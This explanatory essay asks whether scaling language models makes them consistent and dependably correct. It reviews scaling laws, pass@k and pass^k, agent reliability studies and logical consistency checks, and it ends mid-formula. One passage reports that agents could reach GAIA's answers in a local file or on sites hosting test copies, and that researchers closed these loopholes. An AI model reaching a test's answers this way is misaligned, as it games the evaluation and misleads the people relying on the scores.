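# Whether scaling language models makes them consistent and dependably correct

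## What scaling means and what is being asked

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it produces an answer piece by piece. Assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are built on such models. Developers have improved the models largely by scaling, which means training or running them with more data, more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) or more computation, while keeping the method broadly the same. Scaling has greatly raised capability, meaning what a model can do at least some of the time. A reliable model does what it can do on every run, however the request is worded and even when conditions change, and it gives warning when it is likely to fail. Researchers disagree about whether further scaling will make models reliable or whether that requires something else.

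### How a language model is made and used

Training starts with pretraining. Developers split a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. Over trillions of such predictions, the model learns grammar, facts and many ways of solving problems, because all of these help it predict text. At this stage it only continues documents. It may follow a question with an answer, or with more questions if similar documents usually list several in a row.

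Later training turns the model into an assistant. People compare its answers, and developers train it to give the kind that people prefer. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can replace the human judge. The check, called a verifiable reward, might be a known numerical answer or a test that code must pass. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek did this for its R1 model of January 2025. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, a program checks them against fixed rules, and training makes the better ones more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, which means training on rewards. Mathematics suits it well because answers are right or wrong, as Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* points out. That may be one reason why models are better at mathematics than at work that no program can grade.

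To answer a question, the software computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. If the model gives the right digit a probability of 97% at one step of a sum and a wrong digit 3%, about three runs in a hundred will take the wrong digit, and the rest of the answer will build on it unless the model corrects it. The same model can therefore give different answers to the same question. Developers can remove this deliberate randomness by having the software always take the most likely token, although rounding differences in the hardware can still change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. But if the most likely digit is wrong, the model will then get the sum wrong every time.

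### What a scaling law says

Pretraining has its own measure of error, the loss. For each token of text, the error is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. This is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 0.01 for a probability of 0.99. The loss is the average of these values over a great many tokens.

A scaling law is a formula that relates the loss to the resources spent on training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss falls as a power of the computation used, roughly in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computation. Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by about 0.89, a cut of 11%, and the next tenfold increase brings the same proportional cut again. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language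 Models*, fitted a formula with a floor:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A and B are constants. E, estimated at 1.69, is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can know in advance which name a novelist will choose. Formulas like these let developers predict the loss of a large training run from small ones, but they describe only pretraining. They don't cover reinforcement learning or inference-time computation (computation done while the model answers), which have produced much of the progress since.

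A model's average loss can fall smoothly while its answers to particular questions get worse. Suppose one token in 100,000 decides the answers to a certain kind of question, and a new model gives the right token there a probability of 0.1 where the old model gave 0.9. The new model will usually fail those questions, but the change adds only about 0.00002 to the average loss. A tenfold increase in computation might lower the loss by 0.2, so the failures would not be visible in the loss curve.

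Average test scores also don't show whether a model makes its errors at random or on the same questions each time. A model that is wrong 1% of the time may get each question wrong once in a hundred tries, or it may get one question in a hundred wrong every time. Asking several times and taking the majority answer would correct the random errors but not the repeated ones.

Language models' average scores can improve while they still fail at particular simple tasks. According to Mint, about five years ago OpenAI gave a test of simple word problems to a model and to a group of children aged nine to twelve. The children scored 60% and the model 55%. By 2023 OpenAI's best model passed that test easily, yet AI tools of the time were notorious for miscounting the letter r in "strawberry". Researchers in the laboratories could already see that the next generation would count the letters correctly,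 so better models did fix this failure.

A model can get the same score twice without solving all the same problems. GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model from 2025, twice attempted an early version of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the model scored 13% both times, solving six problems in each run and eight different problems across the two, so it solved only four in both runs. The runs used different software around the model, so the second was not an exact repeat of the first.

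### What "scaling alone" can mean

In the narrowest sense, scaling alone means pretraining a model with more parameters on more text and taking answers straight from it. Current products offer little direct evidence about how dependable such a model would be, because their developers also use other kinds of training. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits its September 2026 flagship to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. Products could therefore become dependable even if larger pretraining alone would never make a model dependable.

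A wider definition of scaling also includes more reinforcement learning and more inference-time computation, such as longer reasoning or several attempts. OpenAI's published scores already depend on inference-time computation, since each is the best result at any setting of reasoning effort. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code, OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9% in a single attempt and 68.7% within four. Sol still failed almost a third of the tasks after four attempts, so repetition did not make up for its weaker ability. In ordinary use, somebody also has to know which of the attempts succeeded.

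The widest reading counts the whole system, including the trained model, its time to reason, and the tools and checking software around it. On this reading, the answer can change even if the model doesn't. ARC-AGI-3 is a test made of unfamiliar, game-like environments whose rules the player has to discover. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports running Astra on the test with two different harnesses, which are the software that passes information between model and task. Astra scored 62.7% with a harness that let it carry forward notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9% with one that preserved its internal reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. Extra spending doesn't explain the better result, which cost about $19,000 against $26,000 for the other. By November a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 70.3% and 100.0% on the same two harnesses, according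 to ARC Prize figures that the commentator thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The newest model therefore still falls almost 30 points short on this test with the simpler harness, but not with the other. Whether the gain from changing harnesses is "scaling" depends on whether better memory software counts as keeping the method broadly the same.

Software that checks a model's work can matter even more than memory. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities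 certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the intended statement, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. A model's average accuracy could not have given readers enough reason to trust 17 million lines, but the checkers could, however many mistakes the model made along the way.

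But a checker verifies only the code. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues then showed that the Lean code does not correspond to the paper published with it. Hansen thinks the code probably does capture a solution, but the paper contains a different argument, which no checker had examined.

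### Three senses of consistency

"Consistency", like "scaling", can mean several things. Run-to-run consistency means getting the same outcome when the same task is repeated under the same conditions. An assistant lacks it if it totals a set of expenses on Monday and gives a different total for the same files on Tuesday. Strong models still have this problem. On a test that uses real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts and got the rest wrong at least once, according to OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*.

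A model is logically consistent when its answers to different questions do not contradict one another. A model that says Anna is older than Ben and then says Anna is younger is logically inconsistent, even if it repeats both answers on every run and so has perfect run-to-run consistency. Logical consistency does not guarantee truth, since false answers can also agree with one another.

A system is consistent across tasks if it does not fail at easy tasks in a field where it succeeds at hard ones. People who can do advanced mathematics can nearly always read a clock. Stanford HAI reports that a Google model reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks was right 50.1% of the time, against 90.1% for people. Researchers call this unevenness jagged intelligence. The comparison dates from early 2026 at the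 latest. It also reflects how well models interpret images, because the clock is a picture and the olympiad problem is text. Misreading a clock is still a fair example of an elementary error, because an ordinary person can answer the question and check the answer quickly. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has argued that a system with truly general intelligence would not make such errors.

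### Hard problems in late 2026

Elementary errors stand out because the strongest models now do so well on difficult work. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. Tier 4 consists of 43 exceptionally difficult problems. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8%. Within days of Astra's release, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that AI systems had solved every problem in the tier at least once. These scores reflect scaling in its widest sense, since the standard set-up lets a model run Python code and use up to a million tokens on each problem. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected or removed problems after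 finding errors in 42% of the collection, so earlier models may have lost marks for right answers. Results on unsolved problems are far lower when failures are counted. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems the same 68 open conjectures, with a budget of $300 for each and no human help. Astra resolved 3% and the other four resolved none.

Understanding AI raises the possibility that models will answer the hardest questions in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Some users' experience already suggests this. thezvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. He bases this on his own impressions and on reactions he gathered from other users. Most were negative, though several people working on difficult mathematics were delighted with the model. This is weaker evidence than a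 controlled test. Misjudging a request is also less clearly a failure than misreading a clock, because reasonable people may disagree about what the request meant.

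## Solving a task once and solving it every time

Whether a model fails at random or always on the same tasks matters most for agents, language models that use tools such as a web browser or a company database to carry out tasks in many steps. Suppose an agent handles 60% of refund requests correctly. If it always fails on the same kinds of request, the company can pass those to its staff, but if it might fail on any request, staff have to check them all.

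### Three measures of repeated success

Let p be the chance that a system succeeds at a task in a single run. If the runs are independent, at least one of k runs succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, and pass@k is the average of this probability over all the tasks in a test. All k runs succeed with probability p^k, and pass^k is the average of that over the same tasks. As k grows, pass@k can only rise and pass^k can only fall. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) traces pass@k to a 2021 paper on models that write code and pass^k to a 2024 paper by Yao and colleagues.

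A third measure, outcome consistency, comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University, 2026). It is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the system's chance of solving the task. A task scores 1 if the system always solves it or always fails it, and 0 if success and failure are equally likely. Each task's score equals 1 minus twice the chance that two runs of the task end differently.

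Two hypothetical systems that each succeed 60% of the time show how far these measures can diverge. The first always solves the same six tasks in ten and always fails the rest, while the second has a 60% chance of solving any task on each attempt.

| | Same six tasks in ten every time | 60% chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| pass@5 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| pass^5 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
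| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |

If a system has a 60% chance of success on every task, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds (pass@5) is 1 − 0.4^5, or about 99%. The chance that all five succeed (pass^5) is 0.6^5, or about 8%, and the system's consistency is (1.2 − 1)², or 0.04. Whether this erratic system is more useful than a steady one, which succeeds or fails on the same tasks every time, depends on whether somebody can recognise a correct result. A mathematician with a proof checker would prefer the erratic system, because five attempts will nearly always include a valid proof. A company that sends refunds without checking them would prefer the steady system, because the company can learn which refunds not to give it.

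Researchers can't observe p directly, so they estimate it from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in three runs out of five, both runs succeed in three of the ten possible pairs, so its estimated pass^2 is 0.3. Using only five runs also makes agents look more consistent than they are. A task with an even chance of success should score 0 for consistency, but five runs can't split evenly, and the average score for such a task is 0.2. The erratic system in the table would score about 0.23 in a five-run test rather than 0.04.

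pass^k can't separate steady from erratic systems on its own either. GPT-6.2 Astra's 62.5% on questions about spreadsheets and reports, for example, is a pass^5. A model with a 91% chance on every question would get that score, and so would a model that always answers the same 62.5% correctly and always fails the rest.

### Where real agents fall

Real agents fall between the two imaginary systems. *SWE-agent* (2024) tested an agent built on GPT-4 six times on the same set of programming tasks. The agent solved between 17.3% and 18.7% of the tasks in each run, but 32.7% in at least one run. An agent that always solved the same tasks would have solved about 18% at least once, and one with an equal chance on every task would have solved 69%.

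That agent is now old, but later ones show the same pattern. In *AgentLens* (2026), a coding agent attempted 32 test cases five times each. It passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on the other 16. Its overall quality score hardly changed, with a mean of 67.3 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.9, even though half of the cases could go either way. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents speed up software, covers newer models such as Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Between rounds, the agents' average scores varied by 0.6 to 3.9 points, while an agent's result on a single task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average. Lucky and unlucky runs mostly cancel out across a whole test, but not for a user who has only one task to do.

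### Failing the same way every time

An agent can also be consistent by making the same mistake in every run. Mehta (2026) studied this in *Confident and Wrong*, first titled *Consistency Amplifies*, using 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from Python projects. Four models each attempted every task five times, and a fix counted as working if it passed the project's own tests.

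| Model | Runs that submitted a fix | Runs whose fix passed the tests | Tasks with five submitted fixes, none passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 of 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 of 50 |

GPT-5 submitted a fix in every run, and on 19 tasks all five fixes failed. Each of those tasks would get the maximum outcome consistency score of 1. A company that counted only finished jobs would also miss these failures. Gemini's failures were easier to notice because it often submitted nothing.

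In one of the bugs, a program silently converted a certain kind of array when a user added it to a table. The correct fix was to delete the conversion, but in all five runs Claude kept it and wrote a warning about it. GPT-5 misread the report in the same way. Running such a task again doesn't help, and neither does majority voting. Mehta also asked Claude and GPT-5 to state their understanding of the bug before editing anything, which left Claude's success rate at 65% and raised GPT-5's only from 44% to 46%.

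Mehta's measurements don't support his description of the wrong fixes for a task as "nearly identical". On a scale from 0 to 1, their text overlapped by 0.18 to 0.39, depending on the model. That is far above the 0.01 he found for fixes to unrelated bugs, but any two attempts at the same bug are likely to touch the same code. The count of repeated failures is better evidence, although the projects' tests can be incomplete. A test that wrongly rejects a good fix would reject it in all five runs, so some of these failures may be due to faulty tests. Every model failed in every run on eight of the tasks.

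Varied behaviour across runs is a useful warning sign of error. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta had four models answer 200 questions ten times each and recorded the steps they took. A model was right 82–87% of the time on questions where it followed at most two different sequences of steps, and 41–65% of the time where it followed four or more. A user can therefore treat differences between runs as a reason to check the answer, but even similar runs leave a substantial chance of error.

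### The Princeton study of 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton measured reliability more broadly. They tested 15 models, released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, the model handles customer service for an airline, talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings in a database. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

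Every agent attempted every task five times under unchanged conditions. The researchers then varied the conditions in three ways:

- They had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction in five ways that kept its meaning but imitated hurried users, with typos and abbreviations. A question about the population of the French capital became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?"
- They made tools fail at random with timeouts, server errors and similar faults.
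- They changed the format of data without changing its content, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM".

After each task the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and a separate model looked through the record for broken rules.

Rabanser and colleagues judge outcome consistency to be low across all models. Scores in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public website that publishes the study's results, range from 0.55 to 0.87. The four most accurate agents, which succeed on 75–80% of tasks, are also the four most consistent, scoring between 0.81 and 0.87. At that level, two runs of the same task end differently about 8–12% of the time, compared with about 28% for the agent that scored 0.55. Agents also tended to use the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, and their computing time and cost varied considerably, especially on GAIA.

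The researchers also found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. They suggest that larger models vary more because they can approach a task in more ways. But part of the explanation may be that weak models are consistent because they keep failing. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeds on only 16.7% of tasks but scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, almost as high as the best agents, while an agent that succeeds about half the time has the lowest score. The researchers themselves give repeated failure as the likely reason some agents were more consistent on GAIA's harder questions. Differences in settings may also have affected the comparison. The researchers switched off sampling randomness where they could, but reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, don't allow this, so some small models ran without randomness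 while several of the most capable models ran with it. The finding is good evidence that size alone doesn't guarantee consistency, but weaker evidence that size reduces it.

**Robustness.** Princeton scores robustness as the share of normal accuracy an agent keeps when conditions change. Twelve of the 15 agents kept at least 95% when tools failed, but only two did when the instructions were reworded. Rewording did more damage on GAIA than on τ-bench, probably because τ-bench's airline tasks permit only a few actions, whereas an agent that misreads a GAIA research question can start a completely different search. The high scores for tool failures may partly reflect a mild test. The test software injected a fault into 20% of calls, but according to the paper's pseudocode it then retried the call itself up to three times, so only about 2% of calls would return an error to the agent.

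**Predictability.** Recent models were better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence came closer to their actual success rate, though they remained overconfident on τ-bench. The researchers also measured discrimination, which is whether an agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. The score is the share of success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence rating, so guessing would give 0.5. The agents on the tracker score between 0.54 and 0.75, and the most accurate, at 80% success, has one of the two lowest scores. Discrimination has generally improved in recent models on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest. If an agent is well calibrated but discriminates poorly, a user may know roughly how often it fails but has little help in finding the failures.

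The newest models broke fewer safety rules, such as the requirement to confirm a customer's identity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. The researchers kept safety out of their overall score because an average can hide rare but severe failures.

That overall score gives equal weight to consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that it improved only a little over 24 months, moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily. According to Princeton, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors on GAIA but no more reliable. The gains look small partly because robustness, a third of the score, was already close to its maximum for most agents. On the tracker, overall reliability ranges from 0.69 for the worst agent to 0.87 for the best, so the best agent's shortfall from a perfect score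 is less than half the worst agent's.

The published version also corrects an error in the preprint, whose formula gave a task a consistency of 0 unless all five runs agreed. An agent that succeeded four times out of five therefore scored the same as one that succeeded about half the time. While preparing the new version, the researchers also found that agents could reach GAIA's answers in a file on the same machine or on websites that host copies of the test. They closed these loopholes and still saw the same general trend.

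The study covers only two benchmarks, and one has only 26 tasks, so a single task is worth almost four points of accuracy. It also uses only one set of surrounding software for each benchmark, and different software might change the results. Five runs are too few to detect small differences between models. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites another study in which, even with 500 programming tasks, detecting a gain of two points took about nine runs and detecting a gain of one point took about 36. As of 25 November 2026, the tracker still listed the same 15 agents, so it has no results for GPT-6 Astra or other models released after May.

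### Does enough capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that two imperfect models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how they fail. They accept that a perfectly accurate model would be reliable, since a model that never fails is consistent by definition and is also well calibrated if its stated confidence is always 100%. But they think this has little practical importance, because agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder tests.

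For a given average success rate, pass^5 (the chance of solving a task in all five attempts) and outcome consistency are lowest when every task has the same chance of success. They are highest when the system always solves some tasks and always fails the rest.

| Average success | Possible pass^5 | Possible outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.08 to 0.60 | 0.04 to 1 |
| 80% | 0.33 to 0.80 | 0.36 to 1 |
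| 95% | 0.77 to 0.95 | 0.81 to 1 |
| 99% | 0.95 to 0.99 | 0.96 to 1 |

An average accuracy of 60% tells us almost nothing about an agent's consistency, while an average of 99% nearly determines it, at least over five runs. The objection is therefore right about run-to-run consistency well before accuracy is perfect. The tracker's figures support this, since its four most accurate agents are also its four most consistent. The researchers' remark about harder tests is weaker than it may seem, because a company that wants its refunds processed doesn't care whether researchers have moved on to harder tasks, and agents that reach 99.9% accuracy on refunds will process them consistently.

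But high accuracy doesn't guarantee the other parts of reliability. An agent that is right 99% of the time and claims 99% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. It may also score much lower when the instructions are reworded. Its rare failures could be as minor as a misnamed folder or as serious as a deleted database. The clearest example in the current data is discrimination, the ability to tell successes from failures. The most accurate agent on the tracker is barely better than chance at recognising its own failures.

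### Why identical runs differ

Part of the variation between runs comes from the random choice of tokens. Where a model allowed it, Rabanser and colleagues removed this randomness by setting the temperature, which controls it, to zero. They attribute the remaining variation to the way computers carry out the calculation, citing a 2025 analysis by Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab.

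Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. If it first adds the two 0.4s and then adds the 0.8 to 100, it gets 101. A language model performs a vast number of such additions for every token, many of them in parallel, and their order can change from one run to the next. The order can also depend on how many other customers are using the service, because the server processes several requests together and may divide up the sums differently for a larger batch. The differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are nearly tied.

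In a short answer, this might only replace one word with a synonym. But an agent builds on its earlier steps, so a small difference can change what it does later. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office work in business software, includes a personnel complaint that Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled three times with very different results. The paper attributes such differences to early decisions, such as which application to open first, how to read an ambiguous form field and whether to retry a failed step. Another model, Doubao, scored 0.10 in all three runs, a consistent failure like those in Mehta's study.

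### Agents that operate a computer

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tried to find out which causes of inconsistency matter most. They used OSWorld, a test in which agents carry out tasks on an ordinary desktop with a mouse and keyboard. An agent running on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten. On roughly four tasks in ten, it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others.

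The researchers first removed randomness from three smaller models by setting the temperature to zero and using software whose results don't depend on how many requests the server handles at once. If the models' randomness were the only cause of inconsistency, pass^3 would then have equaled the average success rate, but it was lower. UI-TARS-1.5, for example, succeeded in 29% of single runs but solved only 20.5% of tasks in all three, up from 15.2% with randomness on. OpenCUA also improved, from 12.5% to 18.0%, but Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 22.2% to 16.6%. Even without randomness in the model, the screen can still differ slightly between runs. In a separate test of larger models, cosmetic changes to the desktop cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 from 61% to 56%. GPT-5's score fell by less, possibly by chance, and the score for Kimi K2.5, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, hardly changed.

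Rewriting each task's instructions to state exactly what counted as success helped more. In other trials, the researchers kept the original instructions and let the agent retry up to five times. After a failed attempt, they either told the agent only that it had failed or also explained what it had misunderstood. The table shows the share of tasks that each model then solved in all three runs.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
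|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45% | 61% | 36% |
| Clarified instructions | 58% | 67% | 38% |
| Retries, told only that it failed | 56% | 67% | 50% |
| Retries, told what it misunderstood | 63% | 71% | 63% |

The researchers wrote the clearer instructions by consulting the program that graded the tasks, which ordinary users can't do. Even so, the gains suggest that some of the inconsistency came from vague requests. An agent that interprets a vague request differently on two runs may do competent work both times but satisfy the user only once. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) similarly reports that, across 1,140 runs with six models, consistency depended more on how well people specified the task than on which model they used. Those agents usually chose the same tools in the same order and varied only in the details. This differs from Rabanser and colleagues' earlier finding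 that the order varied, but the newer study used only 19 tasks, and its authors want to repeat it with a larger set.

Even with clear instructions, none of the three models solved more than about two-thirds of the tasks in every run. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues therefore tried giving agents a plan drawn from their own earlier attempts. After two rounds of this, GPT-5 rose from 58% to 65% and Kimi from 38% to 42%. Claude fell from 67% to 63% after the first round and recovered to 66% after the second. The researchers suspect that Claude's plans were poor because it often works by writing code, and the software that reviewed its attempts could not detect what the code had changed. They also supplied that software with a record of which attempts had succeeded, which a user would have to find out by checking the work.

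## Contradictions between a model's own answers

Repeating a task shows whether a model's results are stable. Another way to check a model is to ask it several related questions and see whether the answers could all be true together. This tests logical consistency, and nobody needs to know the right answers to do it. Researchers can therefore use it on forecasts for 2035, or on chess positions that no human can judge. They use four main kinds of test:

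- A model that accepts a claim should reject its negation.
- It should give the same answer when the same question comes in different words.
- Its comparisons should form a chain. If it ranks A over B and B over C, it should rank A over C.
- Its probabilities should fit together. The probabilities of an event and of its negation must sum to one, and a team can't be likelier to win a tournament than to get through the group stage.

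### What a contradiction proves

Suppose a model judges 1,000 claims and the negation of each, and in 100 cases it accepts both. Each of those 100 pairs contains one wrong answer, so at least 100 of the 2,000 answers are wrong, or 5%. In general, if a share c of the pairs are contradictory, the error rate is at least c/2. The true rate may be much higher, because both answers in a consistent pair can be wrong. For example, a model that accepts "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and rejects "Sydney is not the capital of Australia" has made two errors without contradicting itself.

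A similar limit holds for probabilities. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.70 and its negation 0.45. The two should sum to 1 but sum to 1.15, so whatever the right probability is, the errors total at least 0.15 and at least one figure is off by 0.075 or more. Someone who trusted both figures would be willing to pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens and 45 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the buyer would spend $1.15 to receive $1 and lose 15 cents either way. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

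We learn much less about a model when it passes these tests than when it fails them. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) tested models on reworded questions, alongside a simple program that always gave the most common answer for each type of question. The program was 100% consistent but 23.1% accurate. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) points out that a forecaster that gives every event a 50% chance also passes several tests. A model can also pass by declining to answer, since it then never accepts both a claim and its negation. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) reports a trade-off between how coherent models are and how often they commit to an answer. A consistency score therefore means little unless we also know how many questions the model answered.

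### More pretraining

Elazar and colleagues tested models such as Google's BERT, which fill in a missing word in a sentence and are small by today's standards. They wrote 328 sentence patterns for 38 kinds of fact. For example, a model should complete "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on" with the same television network. The larger version of BERT gave matching answers for 61.1% of pairs of wordings, compared with 58.5% for the smaller version. The larger versions of two other models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, scored four and two points higher than their smaller versions. The larger BERT got 48.1% of the facts right with one standard wording, but only 29.5% right with every wording. These scores are on the high side because the researchers limited the models to a list of suitable answers, such as cities for birthplaces.

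Training on more text also helped. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) compared versions of RoBERTa trained on between one million and about 30 billion tokens. Accuracy and consistency under rewording both rose with every increase in data. Much larger models are still inconsistent under rewording, as the Princeton study showed.

Other kinds of consistency can get worse with size. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, tested openly available models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They used each model's token probabilities to estimate how strongly it accepted a word as the completion of a sentence, then calculated how well these estimates satisfied a logical rule. An example passed if the result was better than chance. The table shows the share of examples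 that passed for the smallest and largest model in each family.

| Model | Chain of two facts | Simple implication | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 81.0% | 79.7% | 18.5% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 40.4% | 45.2% | 19.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 52.7% | 68.7% | 23.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 35.2% | 50.0% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 76.4% | 82.8% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 56.4% | 64.1% | 20.9% |

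One simple implication is that if a golden retriever is a dog, it is a mammal. The smallest Gemma model tended to support conclusions like "it is a mammal" more than premises like "it is a dog", while the largest tended to support the premises more. Richardson and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean larger models are worse reasoners overall.

The scoring may also favour models with little knowledge. In formal logic, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so the score is 1 − a(1 − b), where a and b are the model's support for A and B. To pass, a model must score above 0.75, which is what coin flips would give. A model with 0.2 for "dog" and 0.1 for "mammal" scores 0.82 and passes, while one with 0.9 and 0.5 scores 0.55 and fails, although it gives more support to both true statements about golden retrievers. The falling scores are therefore weak evidence that scale harms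 consistency.

The negation results are harder to dismiss. To pass, a model had to accept a word as the completion of exactly one of two opposite sentences, such as "a golden retriever is a" and "a golden retriever is not a". Random guessing would pass about half the time, but every model passed only about a fifth of the examples, and size made almost no difference. The models were fairly small and had only been pretrained, and the test sentences were artificial. The results are therefore better evidence about whether pretraining teaches negation than about finished products, which have had much more training.

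### Forecasts and chess positions

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed using consistency checks to find mistakes in systems that are better than any human judge. They asked two OpenAI models for forecasts and counted large contradictions. For an event and its negation, a contradiction was large if the two probabilities summed to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2.

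| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Event and its negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Reworded questions | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise, or only fall | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The third test asked for values such as the men's 100-metre world record in successive years, which can't get slower. The fourth, based on Bayes' rule, asked for the probabilities of two events, A and B, and of each event given the other. The probability of B times that of A given B should equal the probability of A times that of B given A, because both products are the chance that A and B happen together. The stronger model did far better on the first three tests but only slightly better on the fourth, which combines four answers. Randomness explained little of the inconsistency between answers to reworded questions. When the researchers asked the identical question four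 times, they found less than a fifth as many large contradictions as when they reworded it.

Fluri and colleagues also told GPT-4 to write down the opposite question and answer both together. Its failures on negation fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its failures on rewording rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, so fixing one kind of contradiction doesn't necessarily fix others.

They also tested the consistency of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than people. For example, if a player has only one legal move, the program should rate the position the same before and after it. Leela was nearly always consistent, but in one case its estimate of a player's winning chances changed by 69 percentage points when the researchers rotated or mirrored the board. More inference-time computation improved consistency, though slowly. Letting the program examine eight times as many positions before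 answering cut the number of failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. The number of failures followed a power law, so a tenfold cut would take roughly 13 to 80 times as much searching.

Paleka and colleagues later applied ten checks to newer forecasting models. They measured each contradiction by the profit that a gambler could guarantee by betting against the model, if the model acted as a bookmaker that adjusts its prices as bets come in. For an event with probability p and a negation with probability q, the profit is

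−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

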